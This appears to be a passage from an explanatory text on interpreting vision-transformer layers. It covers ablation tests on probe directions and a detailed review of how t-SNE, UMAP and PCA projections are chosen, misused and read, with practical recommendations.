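Suppose that a probe on block 6 separates cats from dogs along a direction u of length 1. To test whether the network uses that direction, a researcher replaces each feature f with

f − (u · f − m) u

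where m is the average of u · f over many images. Every image then has the same value along u, and everything else in the feature stays as it was. Blocks 7 to 12 run as usual on the altered features. If the network confuses cats and dogs more often than before, the later blocks were using that direction.

The experiment needs a control that removes a random direction along which activations vary about as much between images. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy may come from the disturbance of removing any such direction, rather than from the loss of specific information. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, as with deleted patches, because the network may have a second copy of the information along another direction or in other tokens. For example, removing cat-versus-dog information from the class token at block 6 would have little effect if the patch tokens still held it, because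 block 7 could copy it back.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports experiments that remove misleading features from a trained ViT. For example, ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and a direction in layer 9 responds to graffiti and contributes to the "freight car" score. Switching off this direction, along with misleading features of other classes (seven classes in all), lowered overall accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The network also became better at distinguishing photographs of the real object from photographs with only the misleading feature. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

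This is strong evidence that the network uses these features, because general damage to the network would lower its scores and seems unlikely to make it better at ignoring graffiti. The best available comparison method, which reached 0.917, analyses all the training images of a class, while this method chose each feature from a single photograph.

Larger removals are harder to interpret. The same study selected the features that seemed most important for a prediction at each layer and replaced them with typical values. Averaged over selections of different sizes, this removed 99.6% of the class score above the baseline in the ViT. Replacing the same number of random features removed 78.1%. Most of the effect would therefore have appeared with almost any selection, and only the difference between the two figures is evidence that the chosen features matter more.

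A complementary test kept only the selected features and replaced all the others. The selected features preserved 94.1% of the class score, while random features preserved 30.2%, a much clearer difference. The selection included features from both early and late layers.

A layer's importance to the output can also differ greatly from its probe accuracy. Hoyt and Owen mention an analysis of their CIFAR-10 network with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the parts that produced it. Of the layers they examined, layer 2 was the most important for the network's final accuracy, although a probe at that layer was far less accurate than the full network. They left the details for a separate publication, so the finding is tentative. It could arise because every later layer depends on the edges and colours that the first layers extract, so a mistake there affects all of them.

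## How researchers choose and read projections

Wattenberg and colleagues published a free guide to the weaknesses of t-SNE in 2016, and Coenen and Pearce published one for UMAP in 2019. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers choose projection methods that suit their questions. They reviewed published papers, then interviewed people who use the methods and specialists who study them.

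### A review of 136 papers

Jeon and colleagues surveyed papers in visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. They searched the main visualisation journals and conferences from 2008, the year t-SNE came out, and found 312 papers. They kept the 136 that used an existing projection method to display data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31, although UMAP was only released in 2018.

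Two coders recorded what each paper used its projections for and identified seven tasks. The table lists these tasks, reworded for plots of image features, along with the methods that Jeon and colleagues consider more suitable.

| Task | Question | More suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which images are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which images don't fit their group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
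| Cluster identification | What groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are these two images? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Class separability | How distinct are the labelled classes? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Cluster distance | Which groups are most alike? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Cluster density | Which group varies least? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |

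A paper counted as misusing projections if any of its methods was unsuitable for its task. Most papers used suitable methods for the first three tasks, but far fewer did for the other four. t-SNE had the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse per use. About half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also unsuitable.

In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. Others called t-SNE or UMAP faithful to the data, even when their task required distances that these methods don't preserve. One paper argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex. This is backwards, since a non-convex loss can have many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different plots.

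The counts depend on the coders' judgement. When a paper didn't state its task, the coders inferred it from the examples. Their initial agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.62 means they agreed in 81% of cases. They settled their differences in three rounds of discussion.

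Jeon and colleagues also judged suitability by the method and ignored its settings, partly because almost none of the papers reported those settings. A PCA plot that shows 5% of the variation in the features would therefore count as suitable for class separability, while a carefully checked t-SNE plot of the same features would count as misuse. The review measures how often methods and tasks match, not how often the conclusions were wrong.

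Jeon and colleagues suspect that misuse is more common outside visual analytics, because visualisation specialists ought to know the methods best. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It covers physics, chemistry, biology and business, where authors commonly pointed out clusters but rarely measured distances or asked which cluster a particular point belonged to. Making these coarser claims gives authors fewer opportunities to misread a plot. Neither study focuses on papers about image classifiers.

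### The verdict on class separability

Researchers use a row of UMAP plots for successive blocks to judge class separability, a task that Jeon and colleagues describe as common when researchers use projections to explain a supervised model. They define the task as judging how much the classes mix and how far apart they are. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP can show the mixing well but exaggerate the distances, and they classify both methods as unsuitable for the task as a whole.

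For claims about layers, the two parts should be judged separately. If an author uses UMAP plots only to claim that cats and dogs mix at block 3 but not at block 11, the plots support that kind of claim fairly well, but the paper would probably still count as misuse in the review.

PCA has the advantage of dropping coordinates without stretching the ones it keeps. Two dots in an unscaled PCA plot are therefore never farther apart than the features they represent, so a gap between cats and dogs in the plot is at least as wide in the full feature space.

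Overlap between groups in a PCA plot is weak evidence that they overlap in the full feature space. De Bodt and colleagues projected Wikipedia paragraphs, each represented by 768 numbers, as many as in a ViT-Base class token. The first two PCA axes captured only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot didn't show the topics that UMAP and t-SNE showed. An author who finds a gap with UMAP and none with PCA should measure the separation in the full feature space, because UMAP may have exaggerated the gap or PCA may have hidden it.

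### Why researchers choose UMAP and t-SNE

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use projections in their research, six from visual analytics and six from other fields, including one from computer vision. Eight had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand until the plot was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had tuned settings without understanding what the settings did.

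Tuning a projection's settings until the plot looks right biases the figure towards the conclusion that deep layers group images by class. An author who expects classes to be separate at block 11 and mixed at block 3 may try another setting if the block 11 plot is mixed, but accept a mixed plot of block 3.

Participants also chose methods for social reasons. Five had followed recommendations from colleagues, and two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. So a UMAP plot in a paper is weak evidence that its authors considered whether UMAP suited their question. These proportions may not hold more widely, because there were only 12 participants, some recruited through one university.

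All eight specialists agreed that misuse persists. This is unsurprising, since Jeon and colleagues had recruited people who had written papers addressing the problem, and described the misuse to them before asking why it continued. The specialists' explanations are more informative. Five blamed the excellent software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes other methods inconvenient by comparison. Two suspected that people intrinsically prefer well-separated clusters.

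### How accurately people read projections

*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested 60 people, most of them graduate students, on plots made from eight datasets with 12 methods. The participants answered each question by outlining a group of dots. Precision is the share of the outlined dots that belonged to the correct group, and recall is the share of the correct group that fell inside the outline.

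| Task | Highest precision | Average precision of all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Outline every cluster | 89% (UMAP) | 69% |
| Outline the cluster that contains a marked dot | 86% (UMAP) | 67% |
| Outline the cluster nearest to a marked one | 44% (UMAP) | 32% |
| Outline the densest cluster | 41% (t-SNLE, a linear variant of t-SNE) | 29% |

t-SNE came second in the first two tasks, with about 85% in each. People were much worse at judging distance and density. Going by the number of clusters in each dataset, someone who outlined a cluster perfectly but chose it at random would average about 28% precision in the distance task and 21% in the density task. The average method was only slightly better than that.

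Xia and colleagues predicted that methods that preserve overall distances would do better in the distance task, but they rejected this hypothesis after seeing the results. UMAP had significantly higher precision than PCA (44% against 39%), while PCA had higher recall (74% against 54%). PCA's recall may be due to overlap, since high recall with low precision is typical when clusters run together in a plot and people outline several at once. The study is therefore less clear evidence than Jeon and colleagues suggest when they cite it to show that methods such as PCA help people compare the distances between clusters. The mathematics of UMAP is a better argument against reading distances from its plots than this experiment is.

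The conditions also favoured t-SNE and UMAP. Xia and colleagues chose datasets whose labelled classes were visibly separate in at least one method's plot. They then asked 20 other students, who knew the number and sizes of the classes, to pick the best of five settings for each method that needed tuning, which PCA did not. The scores therefore describe well-tuned plots of data known to contain clusters, whereas a researcher plotting block 3 of a new network doesn't know whether there are any clusters to find.

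Participants also ranked the 12 plots of each dataset by how well the clusters separated. UMAP averaged 9.3 points out of 12, t-SNE 8.6 and PCA 5.9. The rankings correlated with precision in the first task (0.73), so people tended to prefer the methods they read more accurately. In data without clusters, the same preference would lead people to favor plots that show false ones.

Two of the specialists suspected that this preference is intrinsic, but whether it is remains unclear. De Bodt and colleagues summarise a study by Doh and colleagues in which people favoured plots that caught the eye, partly because the classes were separate. But they also cite Lewis and colleagues, who found that novices preferred gradual structures while experts adjusted their preference to the dataset. This suggests that some of the preference for separate clusters comes with experience.

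### What colour changes

Xia and colleagues drew the dots in grey because colour would have interfered with judgements about clusters. Published plots of layers are usually coloured by class, so readers only need to see whether the colours mix and don't have to find the groups themselves.

People seem to judge coloured plots largely by how much the classes mix. According to Xia and colleagues, Aupetit and colleagues compared several measures of class separation and found that the average share of same-class neighbours best predicted human judgements. This counts in favour of UMAP and t-SNE, because readers appear to respond most to the property these methods show best.

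Colour can also suggest a boundary where the dots have no gap. If an evenly spread cloud of dots is red on the left and blue on the right, a reader may see two groups, while the same cloud in grey would look like one. The colours show that neighbours share a class, but they don't show that the classes form separate clusters. *Sanity check for class-coloring-based evaluation of dimension reduction techniques* criticises the common practice of asking readers to judge a projection by how well its colours match its clusters.

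None of these studies measured the effect of colour by showing people the same plots with and without it. An experiment could show one group of readers the plots in grey, a second group the plots in their true class colours and a third group the plots with those colours shuffled, then ask everyone how many clusters they see. A difference between the first two groups would show that class colours change the count, and comparing the third group with the first would show whether shuffled colours do too.

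### Classes that are not clusters

Researchers often judge a projection by how clearly it separates the labelled classes. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Classes are not Clusters* that this assumes the classes form separate clusters in the original data. But one class can form several clusters, and several classes can share a single cluster.

Suppose that at block 3, 40% of an image's nearest neighbours belong to other classes. A plot that also has 40% is accurate in this respect, while a plot with 15% looks cleaner and scores better on class separation. Choosing projections by that score would favour the plot that makes the classes look better separated than they are at block 3. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues propose the scores Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity as replacements. Their conference summary of *Classes are not Clusters* includes guidelines for combining these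 scores with the separation in the plot to infer how well the classes match clusters in the original data.

In an example of merging from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), the connections between points in a dataset with six labels suggested only three clusters: one with three of the classes, one with two, and one with the last class alone. The projection showed the same arrangement. A reader who expected six groups might have blamed the projection and kept changing its settings until six appeared. The same could happen with a middle layer of an image classifier such as ResNet-152, where Doimo found one cluster of mostly animals and one of mostly objects. An accurate plot of that layer would have two large groups, even though the images came from 300 classes.

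The opposite case is a class that splits into several regions. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) shows a class called "abnormal" forming two dense regions in a t-SNE plot, and concludes that the class was certainly not a single cluster in the original data. The t-SNE plot alone can't establish this, because t-SNE sometimes splits a continuous group. The paper's PCA plot is better evidence, because it shows the same class as one large region and two small ones, and PCA can't create a gap that isn't in the data.

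### Two kinds of outlier

Jeon, Park and colleagues recommend t-SNE and UMAP for finding outliers, citing the user study, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show how extreme an outlier is. These claims can both be true because they are about different kinds of outlier.

The user study didn't ask people to find outliers. In the closest task, Xia and colleagues marked a dot in red and asked participants to outline its cluster. The researchers chose difficult cases by marking the point with the lowest silhouette score in each dataset. Participants reached 86% precision with UMAP, which shows that people can usually tell which cluster a borderline point belongs to once someone has pointed it out, but not that they would notice an unusual point by themselves.

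In the papers that Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed, outlier identification typically meant looking for points with doubtful labels. A dog photograph mislabelled "cat" has an ordinary dog feature, so its neighbours are dogs, and t-SNE would probably draw it as a single dot in the cat class's colour among the dog dots. Finding this kind of outlier depends on neighbours, which t-SNE preserves relatively well.

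A corrupted file that the network receives as a black square could have a feature extremely far from all the others, and a t-SNE or UMAP plot could hide this. PCA is more likely to reveal it, because one very distant point adds a lot of variance. The most direct check is to calculate each image's distance to its nearest neighbours in the full feature space and look at the images with the largest distances.

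### The case for projections as exploratory tools

de Bodt and colleagues acknowledge frequent misuse and still defend the plots. They compare a projection to a microscope, which reveals things that researchers then have to investigate. Among their own examples are a cluster of retracted papers that appeared in a map of scientific abstracts, and a common precursor of two cell types.

Projections can also expose errors in the data before anyone draws conclusions from it. De Bodt and colleagues list incorrect labels, duplicated samples and batch effects, which are differences caused by processing samples in separate batches. In a study of image classifiers, a batch effect might appear as two groups of cat photographs from two cameras. A table of accuracies could hide all of these problems, and duplicates shared between the training and test images would inflate the accuracies.

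Their argument about transparency concerns the readers of a paper. Few readers download a published dataset, but anyone can look at a plot and question it. If Niu and colleagues had reported only accuracies for their shoe scans, readers would have had less reason to ask whether the networks were recognising individual pairs.

As de Bodt and colleagues argue, clustering also distorts the data, and a probe reduces a whole layer to its accuracy on labels the researcher picked. If authors gave up projections, they would still show readers a summary, and readers would have less chance of noticing what it left out.

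These are good reasons to make and publish the plots, but they don't justify the usual argument about layers, which treats a plot as evidence for a conclusion. De Bodt and colleagues themselves advise against using two-dimensional plots to support definitive scientific statements, and they concede that a misleading visual impression is hard to overcome. Their success stories are cases in which a pattern led to a finding, and they don't report how many patterns failed to do so. A false lead does little harm if someone tests it, but it can mislead readers if the paper presents the plot without a test.

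### Recommendations for practice

de Bodt and colleagues list 20 recommended practices. The table applies those most relevant to plots of successive layers.

| Recommended practice | Application to a layer-by-layer figure |
|---|---|
| Choose a suitable distance | Euclidean distance is sensitive to the length of a token's vector. Cosine distance ignores it, so high-norm tokens are less likely to form their own group. |
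| Try several methods and settings | Show PCA beside UMAP, and repeat the UMAP plots with different numbers of neighbours. |
| Colour the dots by other properties | Check brightness, camera and image source as well as class. |
| Randomise the order in which dots are drawn | If all the dogs are drawn last, they can cover the cats and make a mixed region look pure. |
| Remove axis ticks from UMAP and t-SNE plots | Without ticks, readers are less likely to compare the widths of gaps between blocks. |
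| Do further analysis on higher-dimensional data | Calculate silhouette scores and clusters from the features, not from the dots. |
| Report quality measures | Give the share of nearest neighbours that each block's plot preserves. |
| Report settings and exploration | State the software version and the range of settings tried. |

Jeon, Park and colleagues offer a shorter procedure in which researchers identify their task, find a projection method and a quality measure that suit it, tune the settings with that measure, and then check where the plot is distorted. In the longer term, they want software to do the repetitive work and warn users about unsuitable settings, but leave the final choice of method to the researcher. They oppose full automation because people who never choose a method or a setting may not learn to recognise a bad plot.

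The two approaches differ in how much they rely on authors learning from written advice. Jeon, Park and colleagues found a similar pattern of misuse when they looked only at papers published after the guides of 2016 and 2019, and they doubt that more papers will help. The guides didn't end misuse, but it might have been more common without them. The proposed software hasn't been tested in a trial either. In *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on the reliability of projections and found that many propose new techniques while few study how to evaluate or interpret the plots.

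De Bodt and colleagues recommend looking at several values for the settings, since each can show a different aspect of the data, while the procedure of Jeon, Park and colleagues searches for the best one. If the quality measure used class labels, the software would select whichever settings separated the classes most, much as some of the interviewed researchers had done by eye. A safer program would use the same settings for every block and choose them with a measure that ignores the labels, such as the share of nearest neighbours that the projection preserves.
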